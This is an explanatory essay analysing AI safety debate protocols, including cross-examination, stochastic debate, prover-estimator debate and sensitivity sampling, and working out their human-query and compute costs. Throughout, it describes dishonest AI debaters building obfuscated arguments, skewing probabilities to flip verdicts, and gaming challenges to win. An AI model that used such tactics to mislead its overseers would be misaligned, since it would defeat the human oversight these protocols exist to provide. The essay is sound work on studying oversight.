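In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The bits can come from the original input or from the transcript. The paper describes computations as circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. For any problem that a circuit can solve, the debate query complexity is at most

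$$\log_2(\text{number of gates}) + 3$$

The protocol is cross-examination again. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't match its inputs. For a circuit with $10^{12}$ gates, that number takes 40 bits. The judge reads it and three more bits: the output Alice claimed for the gate and the values of its two inputs. The total is 43 bits, and doubling the size of the circuit adds one more.

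A second protocol in the paper needs a much shorter transcript. The debaters start at the output gate and take turns pointing to an input of the current gate, until they reach a bit of the original problem. The judge reads every move, so the number of bits read is the number of layers in the circuit plus one. If the trillion-gate circuit has a million layers, the judge reads 1,000,001 bits instead of 43. For a shallow circuit, the second protocol can be as good as cross-examination or better.

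Nobody can reduce the 43 bits by much. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can read fewer than $2^{\ell}$ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any bit of a million-bit input, the judge must be able to read any of them, which requires at least 20 bits. Allowing the judge to choose at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this limit only to about 17. The paper's conclusion mentions "around 20 queries" for an input of this size regardless of the problem's complexity, but that is the lower limit. The protocol itself needs 43 bits with $10^{12}$ gates and 63 with $10^{18}$.

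Raising the lower limit would be hard. Proving that an explicit problem needs $\log_2 n + 6$ bits would also prove that it needs circuits of at least $8n$ gates, and the best such bound the paper cites is about $5n$. Whatever the true minimum is, almost all of this debate's remaining overhead falls on the debaters.

Alice has to write a trillion gate values, and Bob has to check them until he finds an error. The definition of debate query complexity doesn't limit the transcript's length, and the theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For an ordinary logic circuit this is manageable, since a trillion bits fill 125 gigabytes and a computer can produce them in minutes. But an argument in words, at 20 words per step, would run to 20 trillion words, which would take Alice more than 600 years to write at a thousand words per second. The second protocol avoids most of the writing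 but not the computation, because the debaters need to know the gate values to tell where to point.

Counting the bits read is also different from counting human judgments. Of the 43 bits, 40 are an address and the other three are used to check a logic gate. Software could look up the address and check the gate without a person. The paper leaves open how queries about human values would change the total and whether debaters with limited computing power could achieve the same count.

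The argument must also consist of steps a person can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* covers only computations that a person could have checked by reading the full transcript. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about that work, points out that an AI system may reach its answer in far fewer steps than a version for people would need. It may have learned shortcuts during training that no person can follow, and the human-readable argument could be as long as the training data. If the number of steps in the readable version is the square of the number the system takes, an answer that takes the system a million steps needs an argument of a trillion. Debaters could shorten this by expanding only the disputed parts, but that would allow obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with an error that neither side can feasibly locate.

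### When human judgments vary

So far, the judge has given the same answer to a given question every time. Real people disagree, so the second half of the 2023 paper assigns each question a probability of getting a "yes". Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of a query as picking a person at random and recording that person's answer. Alice must now state a probability for each judged step, for example that 75% of people would say a study contains a clear flaw.

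This creates a new way to cheat. In a computation of *T* steps, Alice can misstate every probability by about $1/T$, which is too little to notice at any one step. If the errors all push in the same direction, together they can reverse the result. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how quickly such errors accumulate, and this limit is the Lipschitz constant *K*. Let *M* be the instructions, *O* the real judge, and *O′* any other judge, such as the one Alice's false probabilities describe. Then *K* is a number for which

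$$\left|P[M^{O}=1]-P[M^{O'}=1]\right| < K\cdot\max_z\left|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\right|$$

The left side is the change in the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes". The right side is *K* times the largest change in the probability of a "yes" to any single question *z*.

The paper contrasts two ways of summarising a survey. If the computation reports the average answer, shifting every person's probability by one percentage point shifts the average by at most one point, so *K* is about 1. If it instead reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, small errors in those probabilities can change the result a lot. When 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no", the chance of an odd total is zero. If each person's chance of answering "yes" rises to 0.1%, the chance of an odd total rises to 43%.

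The protocol for a varying judge has a precision parameter $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$. It has one round for each of the *T* steps:

1. Alice states the probability that the step's result is "yes", given the steps so far.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The sum of the two, without its whole-number part, decides whether the step comes out as "yes" with the stated probability.
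3. Bob either accepts the step or challenges it. A challenge ends the debate.
4. If Bob challenges, the judge side collects $r = 192\,d^2\log 100$ answers to that one question. Alice wins if the share of "yes" answers is within $1/(4d)$ of her stated probability.
5. If Bob never challenges, the result of the last step is the verdict.

The random numbers come from separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate. If Alice could see Bob's number before choosing her own, she could pick one that gave the result she wanted. With separate copies, one honest debater is enough to make the sum random. Guan and colleagues warn that their rewinding guarantee fails if a dishonest system has storage outside the part that the verifier resets, and shared files would break this coin toss for the same reason. The problem is easy to avoid by replacing both debaters with an ordinary random number generator,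 as the formalised version of the protocol does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if one run of the instructions gives the right answer with probability above 2/3, this debate gives it with probability at least 3/5. The number of human queries is $O(K^2)$, which doesn't depend on *T*, so they describe the amount of human judgment as constant when *K* is fixed.

### Twenty million queries for one challenge

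The paper doesn't work out the constant, but its formulas are enough to do so. For $K = 1$, *d* is 150. The logarithm is the natural one, so

$$r = 192 \times 150^2 \times 4.605 \approx 19.9\text{ million}$$

All of these queries concern a single step. In the caffeine review, if Alice says that 75% of people would find a flaw in a study and Bob challenges her, about 20 million people must assess the study. Alice wins if between 74.83% and 75.17% of them find a flaw. The entire review takes 1,500 judgments without a debate.

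The crossover point follows directly. If people answer the judged steps themselves, an argument with *T* such steps takes *T* queries. A challenged debate takes about $2\times10^7 \cdot K^2$, so it saves human effort only when

$$T > 2\times 10^7 \cdot K^2$$

At $K = 1$, the argument must contain 20 million judged steps. At $K = 10$, it must contain two billion.

This comparison slightly favours debate because it does not adjust for the lower reliability of the debate's verdict. One direct run is right with probability 2/3, and one debate with probability 3/5. Bringing the chance of a wrong majority below 1% takes 83 direct runs or 231 debates. If Bob challenges in every debate, the crossover for equal reliability rises to about 55 million judged steps.

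Choosing an easier task doesn't help much. If *K* is 1/3 or less, even reversing every human answer can't move the final probability from above 2/3 to below 1/3, so human judgment can't change a "yes" into a "no". Any task where human judgment can be decisive therefore has *K* above 1/3. At *K* = 1/3, the published formula still requires 2.2 million queries per challenge.

No check is run if Bob accepts every step, and two honest debaters would need one in at most a few percent of debates. But a losing Bob has no reason not to challenge, because he sees the result of each coin toss before deciding and the protocol has no penalty for a failed challenge. If the computation is about to end in "yes", he is certain to lose if he accepts the last uncertain step, but has up to a 2% chance of winning through an unlucky sample if he challenges it. A Bob trained only to win would learn to challenge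 whenever he was about to lose. A penalty for failed challenges might prevent this, but it would change the game that the theorem describes.

The protocol needs human answers only during training, where they decide who gets rewarded. If training takes 10,000 debates and each has a challenge at $K = 1$, people must give 200 billion answers. After training, the debaters still run the protocol, but no person answers anything, and the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

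The debaters' overhead is larger still. Under the published protocol, an honest debater makes $192\,d^2\log(100T)$ simulated judgments at every judged step, because its estimates must be accurate across the whole argument. At $K = 1$ and the crossover of 20 million steps, this is about 92 million simulations per step, or $1.8\times10^{15}$ in total. Running the instructions once with a simulated judge takes 20 million simulations. Both debaters must be prepared to run the larger number, since nobody knows beforehand which one is honest.

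A language model might avoid much of that computation by estimating the probability directly instead of running millions of simulations. The estimate would still have to match what people actually say to within 1/1,200, or about 0.08 percentage points. An estimate that 75% of people see a flaw would be too inaccurate if the true share were 74.8%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such accurate predictions "may attribute too much power" to AI systems, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

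### How much of the cost is slack

Some of the 20 million comes from the inequality used in the proof. The proof requires the judge's sample to be accurate to within $1/(8d)$, or 1/1,200, with a 2% chance of error, so that an honest Alice passes and a dishonest one is caught. It uses a version of the Chernoff bound in which the chance that a sample of *N* answers is off by more than *s* is below $2e^{-s^2N/3}$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the same chance by $2e^{-2s^2N}$, which requires only a sixth as many answers and lowers the number from 19.9 million to 3.3 million.

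The choice of $d = 150K$ is also stricter than necessary. The proof starts from the 2/3 success rate of a direct run and subtracts $K/d$ for small undetected errors. It then multiplies by 49/50 twice, once for unlucky samples and once for mistakes in Alice's own estimates. The result is 0.634 with $d = 150K$ and 0.621 with $d = 50K$, both above the promised 0.6. The corresponding calculation for false claims gives 0.399, just below its limit of 0.4. The same proof therefore appears to work with $d = 50K$, which cuts the number of queries by a factor of nine, to about 370,000.

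The judge's sample has to be accurate to 1/1,200 partly because the debaters' estimates may be off by the same amount. If those estimates were almost exact, the published thresholds would work with a sample accurate to 1/600. Combining this looser requirement with Hoeffding's inequality would lower the published figure to about 830,000, and also setting $d = 50K$ would lower it to 92,000. The table applies the changes one after another for $K = 1$. None of the revised figures comes from the paper.

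| Version of the protocol | Human queries per challenge |
|---|---|
| As published | 19.9 million |
| With Hoeffding's inequality | 3.3 million |
| With $d = 50K$ as well | 370,000 |
| With nearly exact debaters as well | 92,000 |

Better proofs can't remove the need for many samples. The guarantee allows the success rate to fall from 2/3 to 3/5, a margin of 1/15. At $K = 1$, errors smaller than 1/15 at each step can't use up that margin, so the judge has to tell apart probabilities that differ by about 6.7 percentage points. If people are evenly split on the disputed question, doing this with a 2% chance of error either way takes roughly 950 answers. This is an estimate for a single test, and nobody has shown that a whole protocol works with so few answers. Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed, which is why that number grows with $K^2$.

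Questions on which nearly everyone agrees need far fewer answers. If Alice says that everyone would approve a clause and the true rate is 93.3%, 57 answers will include at least one objection with 98% probability. For such questions, the number of answers needed grows roughly with *K* instead of $K^2$. The published protocol can't benefit from this, because it collects the same number of answers whatever probability Alice states. It also doesn't stop early, so if Alice says 75% and the true rate is 40%, it still collects 20 million answers even though fewer than a hundred are enough to show that she is wrong.

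The theorem has also been formalised in Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the constants in this version differ from those in the paper, and advise readers to trust the formalised ones if unsure. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, lists a file, Debate/Cost.lean, for the number of queries each player makes. Neither the paper nor the description gives the formalised constants, so the 20 million figure applies to the published protocol, and the formalised one may need fewer. Irving (2023) called the paper "just a baby step" when announcing the code in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. The paper was written to establish a growth rate, and a loose constant does not weaken that kind of proof.

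### When K grows with the argument

The formula is most useful when *K* stays the same as arguments get longer, but nothing guarantees this. The only limit that holds for every computation is that *K* grows no faster than *T*, since *T* small errors can at worst add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that debate saves human queries when *K* grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. With the published constants, *K* also has to be below about $\sqrt{T}/4{,}460$. For an argument with a billion judged steps, debate therefore saves queries only if *K* is 7 or less. With the figure of 370,000, the limit would be about 52.

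A close vote fails this test at every size. Suppose the computation asks *T* yes-or-no questions and reports the majority answer, and people are so evenly divided that the majority comes out right only two times in three. *K* is about $0.8\sqrt{T}$, so $K^2$ grows in proportion to *T*. A challenge then takes more than ten million times as many queries as answering all the questions. Even at 950 answers per test, it would take hundreds of times as many. Making the argument longer wouldn't help. If 90% of people would say "yes" to each question, *K* falls to about 2.5, but then a person could find the majority answer by answering 25 randomly chosen questions.

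The 1,000-clause contract, which passes only if every clause does, is a harder case. If the approval rate for each clause drops from 100% to 99.9%, the contract's chance of passing drops from 100% to 37%. For even smaller drops in the approval rate, the ratio of the second drop to the first approaches 1,000, so *K* is about the same as *T*. The published protocol would need about $2\times10^{13}$ human answers to settle one disputed clause, while a single reader could check the whole contract with 1,000 judgments.

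Repetition can make the contract less sensitive. If nine people vote on each clause and the majority decides, *T* rises to 9,000, but *K* falls from 1,000 to about 7. A few stray votes no longer matter, and the approval rate for every clause has to drop by around ten percentage points before the contract is likely to fail. Majority voting did little for Chen and colleagues' random spot checks, but it helps in a debate because Bob can point straight to the bad clause.

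With *K* at about 7, the published protocol still needs about 1.1 billion answers per challenge, compared with 9,000 for having nine people vote on everything. But almost everyone approves a good clause, so a test that adjusted its sample size to the stated probability might need only about 430 answers. Debate would then save human effort on a contract of ordinary length. The 2023 proof doesn't cover such a test, and the saving would disappear for clauses on which readers are evenly divided.

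## Recursive debate with probability estimates: the price of defeating obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination requires Alice to write out her whole argument, and for hard tasks a readable version can be far longer than the work that produced her answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. To defend the change under cross-examination, the system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance.

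In a recursive debate, the two sides write out only the part they disagree about. For example, a reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes the step that calls a library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check the version without reading the code. If each claim rests on five others and the debate goes ten levels deep, the full argument has almost ten million leaves, but the debaters state only 50 sub-claims.

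This works only if Bob picks a false sub-claim at every level. If he picks a true one, the debate never reaches the error and Alice wins. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always work out which sub-claim is false.

### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found out in 2020 how much depends on that assumption. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges recruited online, who had passed a short reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question. Changes to the rules dealt with most of the simple tricks that early debates exposed, such as evasive answers and ambiguous terms. But *Debate update* reports that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question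 they were using. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their recipe for obfuscated arguments is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, but if neither debater knows whether *A* is true, neither knows which one. Alice then defends both claims in the same way, using new uncertain statements, which gives her four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. Bob knows that *F* is false, but any claim he checks is almost certainly true.

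Factoring is a more concrete example. Nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. If Alice claims that it is prime, a standard test shows almost immediately that she is wrong. She then splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. If he guesses at each split, he needs about a thousand right guesses in a row to reach a factor, and the chance of that is less than 1 in $10^{300}$.

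Adding one binary digit to each prime doubles the number of candidates, so the search time grows exponentially. The best published factoring methods are much faster than guessing, but their running time still grows faster than any polynomial. The honest side's work keeps growing relative to the dishonest side's, so this overhead isn't a constant factor like the 20 million queries of the previous section. In general, if a tree of width *q* and depth *d* has a single false leaf, a Bob who picks at random reaches it with probability $1/q^d$.

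Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring argument would fool a judge for long. An honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof that the primality test works, so failing to find an error is weak evidence for Alice's argument but strong evidence for the proof. The physics arguments had no similar difference for an honest debater to point to. Honest arguments were also long, and many depended on a large number of steps all being right. In two honest arguments they laid out, each with about 30 claims and less than half finished, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the answer in order to favour the honest side.

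They concluded that recursive debate can be trusted only when picking sub-claims at random would expose an error. The argument must either be small or stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They also pointed out that anyone with enough computing power to check that many steps doesn't need recursion, because the debaters can write out the whole argument and a model trained to imitate a human judge can check every step. This takes fewer resources than recursion, so any remedy has to improve on it.

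### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer ask Bob to find the error. He estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. With *d* levels and a number *r* below 1, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability *p* that it is. A trusted coin toss comes up "true" with probability *p*. Alice receives $r^{d+1}$ if the toss agrees with her answer.
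2. Alice says whether *p* is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each sub-claim. His estimates can depend on how the earlier sub-claims turn out, so together they assign a probability to every combination of answers.
4. Trusted coin tosses pick one combination. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "true if most of the sub-claims are true", turns it into a result of 1 or 0. Alice receives $r^k(\text{result}-p)$ if she said "too low", the negative of this if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right". Here *k* is the number of levels left.
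5. Alice picks one sub-claim to continue with. Bob's probability for it becomes the new *p*, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
6. At the bottom, a human judge answers the last sub-claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between that answer and Bob's estimate, depending on whether she predicted the direction of his error.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes rise at each level because $r^k$ grows as *k* falls, and they are highest when the human judge answers. Each debate takes one human query.

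In the factoring example, suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten equally likely ranges and makes a sub-claim that each range contains no factor. Bob answers that exactly one sub-claim is false but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice must now find an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 at full stakes, but she loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob hasn't factored the number.

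### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against an honest argument. If Alice's true claim needs all ten of its sub-claims, Bob can give the claim 0% and each sub-claim 90%. He is then completely wrong about the claim but only ten percentage points off on each sub-claim, and another such split reduces the error to one point. An honest Alice can win only with an argument that doesn't let Bob divide a large error into small ones.

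The quantity that measures this is called stability and written ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most some size in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause an error of at most ρ times that size in the probability of the main claim. If $z^*$ stands for the correct answers to the sub-claims and *M* for the combining rule, every distribution μ that Bob might give must satisfy

$$P_{z\sim\mu}\left[M(z)\ne M(z^*)\right]\;\le\;\rho\cdot\max_i P_{z\sim\mu}\left[z_i\ne z_i^*\right]$$

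When a claim needs all *q* of its sub-claims, ρ equals *q*. When it needs two out of three and all three are true, ρ is 1.5. If Bob gives each of the three a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least two are false can't exceed 15%. A claim that a drug works might count as true if more than half of 90 trials support it. If 60 trials do, reversing the conclusion takes 15 errors, and ρ is 60/15, or 4. If the conclusion can change at all, ρ is at least 1, because Bob can always suppose that the errors occur together.

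The protocol sets *r* to 1/ρ, so the stakes rise by the same factor by which Bob can shrink an error. For example, take a true claim with two levels below it and ρ = 1.5. The stakes are then 0.30 for the opening toss, 0.44 and 0.67 for the two consistency checks, and 1 for the judge. If Bob gives the claim only 40%, he loses 0.18 less on average in the opening toss than he would with an honest estimate. To stay consistent, he must then be at least 40 points off on some sub-claim, which Alice pursues, and at least 27 points off at the next level. If he keeps lying to the end, he loses 0.27 on the judge's answer. If he switches to honest estimates at either level, he loses the same amount in the consistency check there, so lying always loses him more than it gains.

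This definition of ρ comes from a version dated 23 July 2026, which reports an error in the original 2025 definition of stability and replaces it. The old definition limited how wrong each estimate could be, given any outcome of the earlier sub-claims. Suppose nine sub-claims are all true, the majority decides, and Bob gives a 95% chance that all nine are true and a 5% chance that all nine are false. His estimates for each sub-claim and for the main claim are all off by five points. But if the first sub-claim comes up false, his estimate for the second is completely wrong, so the old definition excluded this case. For the errors it did count, a majority of nine would be wrong only about 0.003% of the time.

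The change affects the theorem's guarantee. The 2025 version assumed a ρ of one half, so errors shrank as they moved up the tree, and it derived a large saving for any argument that met this condition. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 unless the conclusion can't change. For example, a majority vote over nine true sub-claims has a ρ of 1.8. The saving now depends on how ρ compares with the width of the tree.

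Many honest arguments have a large ρ. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes commented that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. She noted that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that requires every step to be correct. The corrected definition admits such arguments, but with ρ equal to *q*. The protocol now stops a dishonest Alice from gaining by obfuscation, but it may also stop an honest Alice from gaining by an argument that looks the same. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have been able to build more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments.

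### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

The main theorem has two parts. The first concerns an honest Alice who can solve every sub-claim of a ρ-stable argument. Whatever Bob does, her expected reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

The second part holds even if Alice's argument is unstable and full of sub-claims that nobody can solve. For each strategy that she might follow, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small number η. This Bob is a circuit of size

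$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

where *n* is the length of the question in bits and each gate can run Alice's strategy once.

The reward gap between always telling the truth and always lying is therefore about $1/\rho^{d+1}$. The value of η has to be small compared with this gap, or lying would earn almost as much reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η to $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. They then prove that if training makes Alice's strategy nearly the best one against a Bob who adapts to it, she answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly. This assumes that she can solve the sub-claims, and that her arguments are stable, on all but a fraction ε of questions.

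To put numbers in, suppose that every claim needs two out of three sub-claims and that all three are true, so *q* is 3 and ρ is 1.5. Let the debate have ten levels and the question 1,000 bits, which is about 20 words. With ε = 0.02, Alice is right on more than 90% of questions. Then η is $0.02/1.5^{11}$, or about 0.00023, and with the hidden constant set to 1 the bound is

$$\frac{3\times 2^{9}\times 1000\times 10^2}{0.00023^2}\approx 2.9\times10^{15}$$

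The whole tree has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, leaves. The bound on Bob is 49 billion times larger. At a thousand runs of a model per second, checking every leaf takes about a minute, while a Bob who ran Alice's model at every gate would need 91,000 years for one question. Raising Alice's accuracy from 90% to 99% would multiply the bound by 100. The hidden constant is probably also larger than 1, since the proof uses $(2d+1)^2$ where the formula has $d^2$, and that difference alone multiplies the bound by 4.4 at ten levels.

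The bound grows more slowly than the tree. Each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by 3 and the factor $1/\eta^2$ by $\rho^2$, or 2.25. The bound falls below the number of leaves at a depth of 113, where the tree has about $8\times10^{53}$ leaves. Widening the splits lowers the crossover at first. The table covers the case where a majority decides, all sub-claims are true, and *n* and ε are as before.

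| Sub-claims per split | ρ | Depth at which the bound drops below the tree | Leaves at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 113 | $8\times10^{53}$ |
| 5 | 1.67 | 62 | $2\times10^{43}$ |
| 7 | 1.75 | 49 | $3\times10^{41}$ |
| 9 | 1.8 | 44 | $10^{42}$ |

The tree is smallest when each claim splits into seven sub-claims. Checking that tree at 10^18 leaves per second would take eight quadrillion years, and running the protocol would take about as long.

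The formula also shows which arguments can never reach a crossover. Because η shrinks with $\rho^{d+1}$ and the bound contains $1/\eta^2$, the bound grows as $\rho^{2d}$ while the tree grows as $q^d$. It can fall below the size of the tree only if

$$\rho^2 < q$$

With three sub-claims per split, ρ must be below 1.73. An argument that needs every sub-claim has ρ equal to *q*, so the bound grows as the square of the number of leaves. The most natural way to divide a long calculation produces an argument of this kind, because it claims that the first half and the second half are both correct.

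Making *q* larger satisfies the inequality but also increases the factor $2^{3q}$. Bob's estimates cover all $2^q$ combinations of answers, because errors can occur together. In the proof, correcting these estimates takes a number of steps proportional to the square of $2^q$, and each step updates the whole list. For the 90 drug trials, $\rho^2$ is 16, so the inequality holds easily, but the factor is $2^{270}$, or about $2\times10^{81}$. When ρ is 4, the smallest width that satisfies the inequality is 17 sub-claims, and even then the factor is more than $2\times10^{15}$.

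Splitting a wide vote into narrow ones reduces this factor but makes the argument less stable. A single vote on nine sub-claims has a ρ of 1.8 and a factor of 134 million. Three votes of three, followed by a vote on their results, reduce the factor to 512 at each level, but each of the two levels can multiply an error by 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

The result is much better for human judgments than for computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the inverse of the reward gap to estimate roughly how many debates a developer must run before training receives a useful signal. In the ten-level example, this is about 86 debates with one human query each, compared with about 59,049 for a recursive debate in which Bob picks at random. Human effort therefore falls whenever ρ is well below *q*, a weaker condition than $\rho^2 < q$. Whether the protocol is efficient depends on whether the developer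 is short of human judgments or computation, and on whether a good Bob can be much smaller than the bound.

### How small a trained estimator could be

The formula is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that Bob has to be that large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a matching lower bound exists. Their proof constructs Bob step by step. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can tell his estimates from the truth, he corrects them in the direction the test indicates, until no test succeeds. Each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure "cannot be run". The construction proves that a Bob of limited size exists, but a developer has to hope training will find him or something better.

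Parts of the bound are probably slack. Removing the factor $d^2$ would lower the crossover in the three-way example from a depth of 113 to 80. If only the factor $1/\eta^2$ remained, the crossover would come at a depth of 31, where the tree has about $6\times10^{14}$ leaves. An organisation with a large computing cluster could check that many simple steps, but could not run a language model at every leaf.

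A known alternative to the construction doesn't help at these widths. An earlier algorithm by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues needs compute that grows with $2^q$ instead of its square, but also with the logarithm of the number of strategies Alice could follow, which is roughly the number of bits in her weights. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, that factor is 16 billion, so the alternative needs less compute only with about 34 or more sub-claims per split.

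A language model might do much better than any of these constructions. The proof covers every strategy Alice could follow, whereas a trained Bob faces one Alice, whose habits he may be able to learn. A model can also estimate a few probabilities in a single run. The difficulty is making the estimates accurate enough, since in the ten-level example the proof requires that no test based on Alice's strategy distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth by more than about 1 in 91,000 on average. Less accuracy could perhaps be enough for a trained estimator, especially in the early rounds where the stakes are low, but nobody has shown how much less.

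Training would also have to keep Bob adapted to Alice. The theorem fixes her strategy first, then supplies a Bob to match, and a Bob who can handle one Alice may fail against the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues object that this kind of equilibrium is harder to train for than one in which honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also point out that the guarantee holds on average over questions, so Alice could still get away with a false answer to a particular one. Bob must also have access to the same knowledge as Alice. Irving wrote in reply to a reader that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to use arguments Bob can't defend against.

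Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both roles. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on questions about long reading passages, with larger commercial models standing in for the human judge. Bob trained after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth batch. In up to 100 rounds of training, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and Alice's behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

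Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since they also list small models and weak supervision of the sub-claims as likely contributors. Noisy verdicts from the stand-in judge weakened the training signal further. Their debate trees were shallow, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. Neither system learned its role, so the experiment gives no estimate of how large a working Bob would have to be.

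## Sampling sub-claims by sensitivity: a cheaper protocol and a limit on all protocols

Bob's probability estimates account for most of the computation in prover-estimator debate. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to judge whether sub-claims are true. Instead, he works out how strongly Alice's conclusion depends on each sub-claim, then picks one at random, with higher odds for those it depends on more.

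Their example is an AI agent that has written a social science paper and has to defend one of its modelling assumptions. Everyone agrees beforehand that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most half of the papers support it, so she has misreported at least a sixth of the literature. The misreported papers are all among the two thirds she counts in favour, so they make up at least a quarter of that group. If Bob picks a paper from the group at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding a false sub-claim, even if he knows nothing about the field.

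Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. One misreported paper is enough to reverse the result, and checking one of the 50 at random would catch it only 2% of the time.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The relevant number in both examples is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it equals the stability ρ of their own protocol. It is 4 for the two-thirds majority, 50 for the majority of 50 to 49, and *q* for a claim that needs all *q* of its sub-claims.

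A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights of the blocks containing any one sub-claim must add up to at most 1. The largest total weight these constraints allow is ρ.

A second calculation gives the same number and is more useful to Bob. It puts weights $t_i$ on the sub-claims instead of the blocks:

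$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad t_i\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive block } B$$

In words, every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion must carry a weight of at least 1, and the total weight should be as small as possible. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first calculation as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. Both are linear programs, and their answers are equal by a standard duality theorem. According to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), Scott Aaronson introduced a close relative of the second in 2008 to measure how many bits a randomised verifier must read to check a proof.

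For example, suppose a claim about a drug needs an accurate dosing record and at least two successes in three trials, and Alice says that the record is accurate and all three trials succeeded. The record alone is a sensitive block, and so is any pair of trials. The best weights are 1 for the record and one half for each trial, so ρ is 2.5. Bob divides each weight by ρ to get the probability of picking that sub-claim, which is 40% for the record and 20% for each trial. He therefore has a 40% chance of finding a false record, and the same chance of finding a failed trial if two failed. If he picked evenly among the four sub-claims, he would find a false record only 25% of the time.

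For a simple vote, symmetry gives the weights immediately. An arbitrary rule with 99 sub-claims can have up to $2^{99}$ sensitive blocks, so Bob can solve the linear program only if the rule is simple or the split is narrow. The earlier protocol's factor of $2^{3q}$ applied even to a simple vote.

### One round of the protocol

The developer fixes the rule, the number of levels *d* and an upper limit on ρ. Alice states her answer to the main question. Each round then goes as follows:

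1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims and says which are true. Under the rule, her answers must lead to the answer she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her conclusion. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random according to the weights. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After *d* rounds, a human judge answers the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her. Each debate therefore takes one human query. Each split must also be valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims settle the larger claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can verify this easily, and they don't include these checks in their query count.

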